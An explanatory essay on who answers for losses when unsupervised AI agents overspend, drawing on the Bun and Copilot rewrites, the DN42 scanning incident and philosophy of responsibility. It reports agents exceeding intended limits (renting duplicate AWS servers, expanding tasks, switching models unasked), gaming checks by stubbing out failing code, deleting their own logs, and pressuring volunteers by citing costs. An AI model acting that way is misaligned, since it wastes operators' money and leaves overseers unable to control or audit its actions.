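# Who is accountable when unsupervised, long-running AI agents misspend resources

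## What long-running agents spend, and whose resources they use

An AI agent is an AI model that a program runs in a loop with tools so that it can choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal. A long-running agent does this for hours, days or longer without a person approving each step. The work uses processing power and often money, so the people who start agents give them ways to pay, such as an account with a cloud company, a budget for model use, or sometimes a payment card. When an agent misspends, the loss may fall on the person who started it, a company that sold the processing power, or a stranger who had nothing to do with it. Who should answer for the loss depends largely on what the agent spent and whose it was.

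### How an agent runs up a bill

The model in an agent only takes in text and returns text. The software around it, which engineers call a harness, sends it a task and a list of tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a payment form. The model replies with the name of a tool and an instruction for it. The harness carries out the instruction, adds the result to the end of the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or something outside the loop stops it.

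Many tools require credentials, such as the passwords, card numbers and access keys that give access to an account. A key that can start one server can usually start fifty, regardless of what its owner intended. An agent can also start sub-agents, each of which runs its own loop and so adds its own charges.

Model providers bill by the token, which is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. They charge for both input and output tokens, and agents use far more input than output. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to resend the history every time. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the first step processes 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000, and a run of n steps processes 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 in all. That comes to about 5 million tokens for 100 steps and about 20 million for 200, so a run twice as long costs roughly four times as much. Actual costs grow more slowly because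 providers discount recently processed ("cached") input and harnesses trim old history, but a late step still tends to cost more than an early one.

It is hard to reduce what an agent spends or to predict it exactly. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes a test of a utility that shortens command output before the model receives it. When the missing text mattered, the model sometimes reopened the original or ran the command again, and tasks used more tokens on average than they did without the utility. *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (2026), from the team behind Microsoft's code editor VS Code, reports that each generation of models tends to use more tokens per task than the last. Spending also varies between runs of the same agent and model, which GitHub showed as a spread around each point when it plotted several agents'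 dollar cost per task on a standard benchmark.

### Why people leave agents to work alone

Given all that, it may seem odd that anyone lets an agent run for days. Two large software projects of 2026 explain the attraction.

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. In May its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work and its cost in unusual detail. Sumner spent about three hours working out a translation guide with Claude, Anthropic's model, tried the method on three files, and then ran about 50 looping workflows over 11 days. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. For each agent that wrote code, at least two others only looked for faults in it. The whole port used 5.9 billion fresh input tokens, 72 billion cached input tokens and 690 million output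 tokens, which comes to around $165,000 at list prices. Output made up less than 1% of the tokens, and nearly all the rest was text the provider had already processed at least once. Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

No one could have approved that work step by step. In the busiest hour the agents saved 695 changes, and a reviewer who spent one minute on each would have needed more than eleven hours. Sumner checked the process instead, using a test suite of over a million checks and editing the workflows when they produced bad code. He still spent most of the 11 days reading outputs and looking for problems, so the port is a poor example of an unattended agent, but it shows why close supervision becomes so time-consuming.

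GitHub's project was slower and more cautious. Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's parent company Microsoft, led the rewrite of the software that runs the agents in Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) presents the project as one that was not affordable before agents. It produced over 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. By Toub's own accounting, reported in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), it cost around $120,000 in tokens and took roughly three weeks of his time. He thinks the same work would once have occupied a whole team for a year or two. The new code arrived in 128 instalments, and InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) lists both automated testing and human review among the methods. For one component, Toub divided the job among 15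 child sessions, each with "its own branch, and its own agent loop" (quoted in Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*). GitHub advertised the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) calls that true in a narrow sense, since teammates built parts of the system and reviewed the work. He also points out that no human read all 800,000 lines.

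The savings deserve some suspicion because both companies sell the product that did the work, and a company whose agents wasted $165,000 would have little reason to publicize it. The estimates of human labour are also uncertain. The Pragmatic Engineer's *We need to talk about migrations with AI* observes that engineers make such estimates for projects they would rather not do. But it also describes a conversion done by hand, which the software company Sentry finished in 2021. Converting 95,000 lines took around ten engineers a year and a half and cost perhaps $2–4 million. That is $20 to $40 a line, against about 30 cents a line in model charges for Bun. At the newsletter's assumed cost of $300,000 per engineer, Sumner's three engineers would cost $900,000. His estimate would have to be more than five times too high before the model charges alone matched the saving in wages, and the agents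 would still have saved time.

Sumner counts 19 faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. Lockwood (2026) complained in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that there was still no stable release two months after the merge. Bun released one on 20 August (Bun, 2026). By the end of October, Trigger.dev, a company that runs background tasks for other firms' software, was offering it to customers, according to *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026). So both projects can fairly count as successes.

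The ports were also unusually easy to check because the old program acts as the specification, as Engineer's Codex notes, and tests can compare the new program against it. There is no million-check test suite for an agent told to find a cheaper supplier. An operator who has watched a port go well may still give that agent just as much freedom, with much less justification.

### Who the parties are

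For example, a second-hand bookseller might want an agent to turn photographs of 4,000 books into an online catalogue. She could run the agent herself or hire a web contractor to do it. The table shows who fills each role in the two cases.

| Party | What the party does | Bookseller alone | Bookseller with a contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model or builds the agent software | An AI company | An AI company for the model, a software firm for the agent |
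| Model provider | Runs the model and sells its use by the token | The same AI company | A cloud company that resells the model |
| Cloud host | Rents out machines | Nobody; she uses her own laptop | A second cloud company |
| Operator | Sets the agent running and gives it its task and access | The bookseller | The contractor |
| Resource holder | Controls the account, budget or hardware that the agent draws on | The bookseller | The bookshop, which owns the accounts |
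| User | Makes requests of the agent or relies on its work | The bookseller | The shop's staff |
| Third party | Has no part in the arrangement but feels its effects | The owner of a website the agent visits | The owner of a website the agent visits |

When a person runs an agent at home for herself, she is the operator, resource holder and user, so she is mostly accountable to herself if it wastes money. When a contractor is involved, the person who writes the agent's instructions is no longer the person who pays for the results.

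Large companies combine these roles in different ways. Sumner was the operator of the Bun agents, but Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025 and employed him, and it both developed and ran the model. The $165,000 is what an outside customer would have paid. Lockwood works this out at $15,000 a day, far more than many people who maintain free software can afford. GitHub sells a version of Copilot that can "work independently in the background", according to its *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. When GitHub introduced its coding agent, it ran the agent on its own cloud machines. A customer there gets both the agent and the computer it works on from one company.

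Pricing determines who first bears the cost of an overrun. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Copilot used to be almost the only coding agent that charged per request. A request that started a long, token-intensive job therefore reduced GitHub's margin, while the customer paid the same. GitHub then introduced token-based limits per session and per week. Under per-token billing with no limit, the customer would bear the cost of the same job.

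### What an agent can spend

Compute is the processing power used to run an agent's model and any programs the agent starts. These two uses usually appear on separate bills.

Charges for metered model use grow with every step an agent takes, even when it is stuck, until its program ends.

An agent with the right credentials can rent cloud servers, and the host charges for the time they run, even if they do nothing useful. They keep running after the agent has finished unless somebody has arranged for them to shut down. Some services reduce this waste. Allam says that Trigger.dev takes a machine back while a task is waiting and does not charge for the pause. Machine costs are also easy to leave out of the total. The $165,000 for Bun covers tokens, and Lockwood observes that it does not seem to include the cluster of machines that repeatedly ran the tests.

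An agent can also pay money to sellers. The bookseller's agent might buy a web address, a subscription to a database of book details, or a batch of stock. Stopping the agent does not recover this money, because it has gone to a seller outside the arrangement, who may have shipped goods or turned away other buyers by the time anyone notices the purchase.

### How the spending goes wrong

An agent can misspend any of these resources in three ways, each involving different people. It can waste resources while acting within its authority, which is mostly a problem for whoever pays the bill. It can spend beyond what the operator intended, which raises the question of whether a seller or host can still demand payment. Or it can use resources that belong to someone else, who never agreed to anything.

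The first kind of misspending is waste, where an agent does its assigned job with resources it may use but consumes more than the result is worth. The bookseller's agent might identify the same 4,000 covers every night because it never saves the answers. In a real case, the Bun port, agents sharing a workspace began undoing each other's work about two minutes into the full run. One set aside unsaved changes, another restored them, and then a further command threw changes away. Later, when instructed to get the code to compile, agents replaced the failing functions with empty stand-ins. The spending would have continued if Sumner hadn't noticed both problems and changed the instructions.

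An agent spends beyond what its operator meant when it takes a step that its credentials allow but its operator never had in mind. Suppose the bookseller expects to spend forty dollars, and her agent rents twenty powerful graphics servers to get through the photographs faster. The account permits the rental and the catalogue may even be excellent, but she didn't mean to spend that much. This category is hard to apply because operators seldom write down what they mean, and what they mean can change. Sumner set out to spend a week testing whether a new model could do the port, and did not expect it to work. A few days in, he decided to merge the result. If he had been away, it would be hard to say whether the later tokens went on the job he had set or on a larger one that nobody had yet approved.

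The last failure does not depend on what the operator meant. Suppose the contractor's agent finds, in an old project file, a login for a book database that a different client pays for, and uses it. Neither the contractor nor the bookseller can give permission on that client's behalf, even if the sum is small or the catalogue needed the data.

The same behaviour can fall under different headings depending on whose machine it happens on. Some of Bun's tests use up every network connection on a computer, write gigabytes to its disk or start around 10,000 processes. Sumner decided the tests needed "stronger isolation than 'please'" and had the operating system limit their memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. His own project was using this rented server, and it lost some time to the crashes. If another firm had shared the server, the crashes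 would also have interrupted that firm's service.

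## How unattended spending runs away

People can supervise an agent by approving particular actions before it takes them, by monitoring the work as it happens with the ability to stop it, or by reviewing the results, the records or the bill afterwards. Only approval can prevent a loss outright, but monitoring can keep a loss small. Review happens after the money is spent, though it may help the operator get a refund or set up the next run more carefully.

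Anyone who leaves an agent to work for days, as Sumner did with Bun, gives up most approval, because the attraction is not having to approve each step. Monitoring can take its place, but not always. In a case Fortune (2026) described in March, an engineer named Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to update a website, and let it make and carry out changes from end to end. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, it began deleting the live site, including a database that held years of course material. Grigorev noticed too late to save the database and needed help from Amazon's support staff to recover the data. Monitoring works best when damage builds up slowly enough for somebody to step in. Metered spending often builds up that slowly, so it is surprising how large some of the bills have become.

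One reason may be that each person now has more to watch. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that more than 10% of the users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage three or more agents simultaneously at least once a week. The share of individual users who had handed over at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. An agent may finish such a job much faster than a person, so this doesn't prove that agents run unwatched for longer. But someone with three large jobs under way can't follow everything the agents do.

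### The DN42 scan

DN42 is a private network on which hobbyists practise the techniques that internet providers use to route traffic. Volunteers maintain its registry, and newcomers join by submitting a file for them to accept. On 9 May 2026, an agent posted a public request there under the username JertLinc3522. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the message. The agent's user wanted it to join and index the network by the following week, when its key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would expire.

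The agent also asked the volunteers to register it, because its instructions did not let it write code in shared repositories. They told it to read the guide and ask its owner for permission. The operator agreed, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post drafted with AI help and based on one by Lan Tian. So the agent stopped to ask before writing a registration file, but not before renting servers.

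To index a network, an agent has to scan it, which means sending test messages to addresses to see which machines respond and what services they offer. According to Lan Tian's post, scans are fairly common on DN42, and people who run them usually announce them first, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable speed. The agent proposed to scan every hour at 100 gigabits per second, which is 100 to 1,000 times what many members' connections can carry.

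The operator had given the agent full access to AWS, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*. The agent decided it needed five large machines, each with 48 virtual processors, along with other services to spread the load. It described them in a template, a file from which AWS can create a set of machines and services automatically. Then it applied the template repeatedly, which duplicated the whole set. One DN42 member later complained about "rogue agents spinning up 30 aws servers". If that count is right, it would be six sets of the original five. Members thought a $5-a-month server could have handled the work.

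No number of servers could have completed the scan the agent proposed, though. The block it wanted to scan contains about 2^120 addresses. One DN42 participant estimated that scanning a single standard subnet, with 2^64 addresses, would take on the order of a thousand years at the proposed speed. The block contains 2^56 such subnets, or about 72 million billion. Some of the spending on an ordinary job stops when the job finishes, but this scan could never have finished, so something else would have had to stop that spending.

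The volunteers had noticed the agent within hours and were suspicious of it. The agent kept reminding them that its machines were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". By then they had quietly agreed to waste its tokens and its owner's cloud budget. They asked it to calculate scanning times and sent it to a web page full of random words, which it recognised as useless. People were therefore following the agent closely while the bill grew, but some of them wanted it to grow and none could shut the agent down.

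The operator stopped the agent about a day after it started, after noticing a $6,531.30 charge on a payment card. In a message, the operator asked the volunteers to accept the registration after all, so the agent had evidently not joined the network yet. At least part of the money had therefore paid for machines that had no network to work on. The operator promised to use a smaller agent with a restricted key, and concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". Someone claiming to be the operator then emailed the DN42 mailing list to ask for donations towards the bill, and the members refused. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894, waiving $4,637, or 71% of the charge.

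Nobody approved the machines, and nobody who could stop them was watching. The only supervision was a very basic review when the charge reached the card. The amounts may be unreliable because they come from the operator, who was asking strangers for money at the time. One member thought from the start that the talk of a deadline sounded like a scam. But the agent's plan and messages were public, and they show how an agent could run up such a bill even if the exact figure is wrong.

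### Why the warning comes late

Even if the operator had set a spending alert on AWS, it might well have arrived after the agent had stopped, too late to prevent the spending.

When an agent starts a cloud machine, AWS logs the command in its CloudTrail service within minutes, but the machine's cost can take up to 24 hours to appear in the billing data, as InfoQ explains. AWS's budget alerts rely on this billing data. A host can log a command immediately, but a charge depends on how long the machine runs and how much data it sends, so the host has to collect the usage and price it first.

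If the DN42 operator had set an alert at $50, the bill would have passed that amount after about 11 minutes, since it rose by an average of $272 an hour. But if the alert had been delayed by a full day, the bill would have reached around $6,580 by the time it arrived. Even an eight-hour delay would have let the bill reach more than $2,200. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* recommends a billing alarm so that the operator finds out before the bill reaches $6,531, or a small program that checks the bill every hour and kills the agent. This advice seems too optimistic, because an alarm can arrive too late and checking more often does not help much if the billing figures are hours old.

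The same delay hurts victims of theft, even when no AI agent has misjudged anything. InfoQ also describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took access keys from one of its machines and used them to run Claude models through Bedrock, AWS's service for renting AI models. The charge for one day was $14,000. One practitioner pointed out that even an automatic block, if it depended on the budget system, could have let the thieves spend for hours before it took effect.

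An operator who wants to know sooner can ask for an alert when a machine starts. Tobias Schmidt, the AWS consultant who described the agency's case, suggests doing this for large machines. At DN42, the first of the five machines would have set off an alert within minutes, and each duplicate set would have set off more. An alert doesn't show whether a machine is worth its price, though, and an agent with good reason to start many machines will set off so many alerts that its operator may stop reading them. If the alerts cover only large machines, an agent that starts hundreds of small ones might not set off any. Still, a false alarm takes only a minute of someone's time, which is better than finding out a day later.

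### Loss as a rate multiplied by time

For metered spending, a simple rule gives the size of the loss:

loss = spending rate × time to notice and stop

The DN42 loss of $6,531 over 24 hours averaged about $272 an hour. At that rate, the loss would have been about $68 if the operator had noticed and stopped everything after 15 minutes. An alert sent when machines start would have made that possible, provided someone was awake to receive it. The log entry might take five minutes to appear, leaving ten minutes to read the alert and shut the machines down.

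The $272 an hour is an average, and the real rate probably rose during the day as the agent added duplicates. If the rate had risen steadily from zero, the loss would have grown with the square of the time. An operator who stopped the agent after fifteen minutes, or 1/96 of a day, would then have lost only 1/9,216 of the total, or 71 cents. But the agent began with five large machines, so the loss would probably have been between 71 cents and $68, the loss at the average rate. When an agent keeps adding resources, the last hours cost the most, so noticing early is even more useful.

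Stopping an agent has to include stopping everything it has started, including its rented machines and any sub-agents that run as separate programs. An operator who has to find thirty servers in an unfamiliar control panel could easily take longer to stop the loss than to notice it.

The rule does not work for purchases. If the bookseller's agent buys $6,000 of stock in one transaction, there is no meaningful rate of spending, and noticing after 15 minutes is little better than noticing after a day. Only approval before the payment, or a limit that blocks it, would prevent the loss.

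Spending can also be much faster than it was at DN42. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, describes a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. An unnamed global financial company used an agent to find and reconcile errors in its accounts. The agent came across a damaged record with an empty value where there should have been data. Its tool for formatting records failed, and it kept retrying. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges, the figure in the headline of Pogorelec's (2026) *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. It also disrupted live transactions, because the company had let it write directly to the billing databases.

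Trying again is often right, because a website that fails to respond now may respond in ten seconds. But retrying doesn't repair a damaged record, even on the fifteen-thousandth attempt, and the agent had no rule that made it give up and ask a person. Churchill, whose firm runs its own agents, concludes that the company had failed to specify how far the agent could go, which seems fair.

The calls averaged about $3.33 each, at a rate of more than four a second. The table compares this with the other cases and includes one more figure on theft. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that thieves with stolen access to AI models have in some cases run up more than $100,000 in a day. The thefts show how quickly an account can lose money when nothing limits spending, though they don't show how agents behave.

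| Case | Reported charge | Period | Average per hour | Cost of 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 agent | $6,531 | About 24 hours | $272 | $68 |
| Stolen keys at the small agency | $14,000 | One day | $583 | $146 |
| Stolen model access, some cases | Over $100,000 | One day | Over $4,100 | Over $1,000 |
| Accounting agent | About $50,000 | Under an hour | At least $50,000 | At least $12,500 |

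The accounting agent spent money at least 180 times as fast as the one at DN42. To limit its loss to $68, someone would have had to stop it within about five seconds, and nobody can monitor an agent that closely for long. Someone who checked every half hour would have been far more attentive than the DN42 operator and would still have lost around $25,000. An agent that spends this fast has to be stopped automatically, by a hard cap or retry limit that someone has set in advance.

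### A disputed estimate from a Codex user

The largest figure of this kind is also the least reliable. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports the account of a Codex user who asked the agent on 10 July to check one product's user interface. The user said the agent created 826 sub-tasks, switched to a more powerful model without asking, and moved on to servers, login systems, audits and release work. The user estimated the cost at $78,000 and had set no spending limit. The software was an alpha version, an early release meant for testing.

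The $78,000 is the user's own estimate, not a confirmed bill, although the headline presents it as money spent. It is hard to reconcile with the reported token counts. One group of 104 sub-tasks reportedly recorded 147.9 billion tokens. The whole Bun port used about 79 billion, at an average list price of roughly $2.10 per million. At that price, the group alone would have cost around $310,000, four times the estimate for all 826 sub-tasks. Differences in model prices, cheaper rates for cached text, or a counter on the user's computer that counted the same text more than once could explain the gap. Only an invoice could settle the amount, and until one appears the case is better evidence of how a task can spread than of how much it cost.

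If the account is right, the way the job spread would also have made it hard to detect. Divided evenly among 826 sub-tasks, $78,000 comes to about $94 each, which might not look alarming on its own. Cross cites the security firm Forcepoint, which calls this problem "denial of wallet". One ordinary-looking request turns into hundreds of operations, each too small to trigger a limit. A useful alert would have to add up the cost of all the operations that came from the original request.

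The user had neither approved the extra work nor monitored it, and reviewing it was difficult because the agent had reportedly deleted most of its own logs. The user recovered about 2,550 older threads, but these contained only basic details and no record of what the agent had done. Without logs, it is very hard for a customer with a strange bill to work out whether the agent did too much or the company charged too much. Cross reports that OpenAI opened an investigation in September into overbilling in another of its agent products and promised refunds. An operator whose agent deletes its records may be unable to explain the loss to anyone, including a company that might otherwise refund it.

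### How common runaway bills are

All these cases became public because they were dramatic or embarrassing, so they are weak evidence of how often agents overspend. The security company Cyera attempted a count in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. It reviewed more than 7,200 public reports of AI incidents and verified 344 in which agents had damaged businesses between September 2023 and May 2026. In 188 of these, no outside attacker was involved.

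Cyera classed 137 incidents as real-world damage, such as broken systems, lost money and unauthorised actions. Only 19 of these involved financial harm according to Cyera's text, or 10 according to its chart, which is 7% to 14% of the total. The financial harm category also covers trading agents that lost their owners' capital. Deletion of data and code was much more common, with 65 or 69 incidents.

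Even the higher number is probably too low. Customers tend to notice when an agent deletes a company's database, but when an agent wastes $900 on servers, the company pays the bill and has no reason to tell anyone. Cyera sells security products, which gives it an interest in finding incidents, but that would raise the count in every category and would not explain why financial harm makes up such a small share.

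### Whether agents watch their own spending

An agent that tracked its own costs would need less supervision, but it can do this only if its harness sends it prices or a running total. Without these, it can't compare its spending with a budget, and telling it to be economical is of limited use. Costs are also hard to forecast because they vary from run to run.

Knowing the cost may not stop an agent from overspending either. The DN42 agent told the volunteers that its machines were using up credits every hour. It could have shut them down and restarted them once it had joined the network, which would have taken minutes. Instead it cited the expense to urge the volunteers to hurry. A careless employee with a company card might do the same. This is also only one agent, and another model with clearer instructions might have behaved better.

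An agent also needs to know how much spending is too much, which depends on whose money it is. Cross reports that in August the top tenth of OpenAI's own researchers were using more than $7,000 of tokens a day, at the prices outside customers pay. That is more than the entire DN42 bill, which was a disaster for a hobbyist. An agent can't tell whether it is working for a hobbyist or one of these researchers unless somebody gives it a spending limit.

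Sometimes the waste comes more from the harness, the software that runs the model, than from the model itself. In *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, Ivan Oparin's firm, Relux Works, examined its own archive of 3,808 Codex sessions. Just 52 of them used half the input tokens. All 52 ran in "goal mode", which keeps the agent working towards a goal, and on average each used about 72 times as much input as an ordinary session. Some of that was probably real work, since people are likely to choose goal mode for their biggest jobs. But Oparin found that the harness restarted the model 0.03 seconds after every turn, even when the model was only waiting for something else to finish. It also required the model to prove that it was waiting by checking repeatedly, and each check made the model process the whole history again.

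An agent that processes a 300,000-token history every time it checks on a task will use 144 million tokens if it checks once a minute for eight hours, even if nothing changes. An operator could write sensible instructions and still receive that bill. Monitoring would show that the agent was active, but not necessarily that it was only waiting. The operator would have good reason to ask the software's developer to explain the charge.

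## Responsibility, accountability and liability told apart

When an agent runs up an unwanted bill, people ask who is responsible. That question can mean at least four things, and people easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to the others.

A person *causes* a loss if it would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without something she did. She is *to blame* for it if she did something wrong and has no good excuse. She is *accountable* for it if her role includes explaining what happened and facing consequences. She is *liable* for it if the law requires her to bear or repair the loss.

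These often go together, but each can occur alone. Suppose the second-hand bookseller's agent wastes a night retrying failed searches because a book database has changed the layout of its site. The site's owner caused the loss, but did nothing wrong, has no duty to explain the change to the bookseller and owes her nothing. A customer who saw the agent list one book four hundred times, and kept quiet because it amused him, neither caused the problem nor owes any money, though most people would blame him a little. If a contractor's firm ran the agent, a manager appointed the next morning would have to explain a loss that happened before she arrived. The firm's insurer might have to pay for the loss even if it knew nothing about the agent.

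Accountability and liability also affect different parties. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes accountability as pressure on a person who knows, while deciding, that a bad decision may damage her career. Liability gives the company that deployed or sold the system a reason to prevent harm. Neither gives the agent anything to lose when it acts, although engineers can retrain it or shut it down afterwards. Nobody expects an autopilot to be accountable either, so one could argue that regulating the companies involved is enough. DeBardeleben partly agrees, but argues that companies have to turn their liability into limits and records before the agent acts, because otherwise liability mostly settles who pays afterwards.

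### The DN42 operator's plea

The operator of the DN42 agent confused these meanings. After the $6,531 charge, the operator told the volunteers that "the mistake was from AI agent not from Human" and that a refund was therefore due. This is partly true as a statement about causes, since the agent chose the machines. But the operator's decision to give it full access to AWS was also a cause, and the volunteers' decision to waste its cloud budget was perhaps another.

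The plea would excuse the operator from blame only if some further fact supported it. The operator might have had no way of knowing that an agent with full access could spend thousands of dollars. Or the operator might have taken a sensible precaution that failed, such as a hard cap that did not work, or relied on a developer's promise that the agent would ask before renting anything. There is no sign of a failed precaution. Ignorance is more plausible, and some online readers of the story wondered whether the operator was a teenager. It is fair to blame a beginner less than a professional, but anyone who gives a cloud company a payment card should expect it to charge for what it rents out.

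Showing that the agent was at fault wouldn't help either. If a shop assistant wastes money on the company card, the assistant's fault doesn't clear an owner who handed over the card without a limit.

Even with a complete excuse, the volunteers would not have owed the operator a refund, because they had sold the operator nothing. AWS, as the seller, could waive most of the bill without deciding whose mistake it was. A better argument for the operator was that the volunteers had deliberately tried to increase the bill. That argument would at least have concerned something they did, though it would be hard to show how much of the $6,531 they had caused.

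*An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* takes a harder line and calls the operator's decision to buy the tool the "proximate cause" of the loss, meaning a cause close enough to the loss to count. But plenty of people buy agents and lose nothing. The proximate cause seems instead to be this operator's decision to give the agent an unrestricted key and leave it alone for a day.

### The responsibility gap

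The operator's plea is a crude version of a serious philosophical argument. People traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines are different because neither maker nor operator can predict, even in principle, what they will do, so nobody can fairly hold either responsible for it. Society could stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

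Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He considers its designers, the officer who ordered its use and the machine itself. He accepts that an army could insist on blaming the officer, but officers would then sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). The machine can't take the blame either, because nobody can punish it.

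Applied to an agent's spending, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is to blame for a loss only if she could have foreseen it and could have prevented it.
2. What a learning system does depends on what it has learned and what it encounters, so its developer and operator cannot foresee its particular actions.
3. The system chooses those actions without asking, so they cannot prevent them either.
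4. Therefore neither the developer nor the operator is to blame for a loss that results.
5. The system is not to blame, because punishment means nothing to it.
6. Therefore, unless somebody else was involved, nobody is to blame.

Matthias extended the conclusion from blame to liability. That step requires further argument, because a party can owe money without having foreseen or controlled anything, as the insurer does in the bookseller's case.

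The responsibility gap is also less troubling for money than for war. After a war crime, it seems that somebody should stand trial. When a storm floods a bookshop, nobody looks for a culprit, and the bookseller mainly needs to know who will pay for the damage.

### Whether the gap is real

The weakest part of the argument is its idea of foresight. Someone who lends a car to a drunk friend can foresee that he may well crash, even if she can't predict where. Similarly, if the bookseller gives an agent an unlimited account, she can foresee that it may spend too much, even if she can't predict which servers it will rent. She can prevent the overspending by limiting the agent's access. So her decision to delegate can be blameworthy even if nobody could have predicted exactly what the agent did.

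Many supposed gaps then turn out to be ordinary negligence, which roughly means failing to take reasonable care, though the legal test is more exact. The DN42 loss looks like an example.

Responsibility also depends on the setting. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke disagrees with Sparrow and argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. A company with managers and budgets has a similar structure, but a hobbyist with a cloud account doesn't. There are also fewer people who could be responsible in the hobbyist's case.

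People can also accept responsibility in advance. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue for "strict moral answerability". Under this view, the person who starts an agent must answer for what it does even if she was not at fault, because she had a chance to take precautions beforehand. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour without her checking each one. If it turned away a student who urgently needed her help, she would owe the student an explanation, even if her instructions had been sensible.

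This gives the student someone to turn to, though it doesn't refute the gap argument, since the research leader may still not be to blame. It also partly answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, because a person who knows the terms beforehand can decline the role. A junior employee whose boss tells her to run the agent can't decline as easily, so her acceptance should count for less.

Some real gaps probably remain. An operator could use a restricted key, a hard cap and a careful trial run, and still lose $200 to behaviour nobody had seen before. It would be harsh to blame anyone for that, but the loss is small and the operator can still explain it and pay for it. An agent with no living or identifiable owner is a harder case because, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) points out, a search for a responsible person would find nobody.

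### Meaningful human control over a week

Two conditions for "meaningful human control" of an automated system could help to judge whether people have prepared enough before an agent starts. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed them in 2018, and Baum and colleagues adapt them to agents. *Tracking* means that the system responds to the reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if their reasons were different. *Tracing* means that at least one person who helped to design or operate the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it.

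Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system constantly, so an agent left alone for a week could meet both. Tracking gets harder as the week goes on, though. Suppose the bookseller starts her agent on Monday, and on Wednesday her landlord ends the lease, so she decides to sell all her stock to a dealer and no longer needs a catalogue. The agent keeps paying to identify books until Sunday because it has no way of learning that her reasons have changed. She could avoid this by having the agent stop unless she confirms each morning that she still wants the work, though a job that lasts an hour rarely needs such a rule.

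An agent can also follow some of its operator's reasons and miss others. Baum and colleagues distinguish proximal reasons, which are close to a particular action, from distal reasons, such as long-term plans and values. A self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly and still ignore its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the DN42 agent followed its instruction about shared repositories but didn't take into account that indexing a hobby network isn't worth thousands of dollars, which the operator probably never thought to mention.

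A human assistant would probably have known this or learned it in conversation. Baum and colleagues argue that an agent can't reliably pick up such things, so the person in charge has to write them down beforehand and specify when the agent must stop and ask.

Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways that can go wrong, and they look for responsibility in a different place for each. In a failure of specification, the bookseller may forget to mention a budget. In a failure of translation, she may say forty dollars and the contractor may type four hundred. A failure of compliance occurs when the limit is correct but the agent finds a way around it. In a failure of inspection, the log may record the overspending on the first night, but nobody reads it until Sunday. The bookseller's own omission would explain a missing budget, while the contractor would have to answer for a mistyped one.

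The tracing condition is easier to maintain for a week. The contractor can meet it while he is asleep, provided that he understands what the agent might do and has agreed to answer for it. But if he leaves the firm on Thursday and nobody takes over, the agent keeps running while nobody meets the condition.

The DN42 operator may not have met the condition at all, since they concluded from the bill that the next agent should be better. It would be strange to excuse this lack of understanding, because people could then avoid blame by learning less about the agents they run. It makes more sense to treat tracking and tracing as standards for setting up an agent, so that someone who ignores them has already been careless, whatever the agent does next.

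### Blame spread over many hands

In a large organisation, different people may understand an agent, pay for it and check its work. Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) calls this the problem of "many hands". When many people contribute to a computer system, it can be hard to find anyone who is clearly to blame for a failure. Nissenbaum also lists blaming the computer as a barrier to accountability, and the DN42 plea fits that description fairly well.

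Udinmwen (2026) reports a possible example in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*. Amazon spent $1.8 million on an AI coding project that went wrong, and nobody noticed for nearly five months. That is about $500 an hour, nearly twice the rate at DN42. At DN42, a charge on the operator's card revealed the problem. But in a big company, the engineer who starts an agent may assume a manager is watching the cost, while the manager assumes the finance department is.

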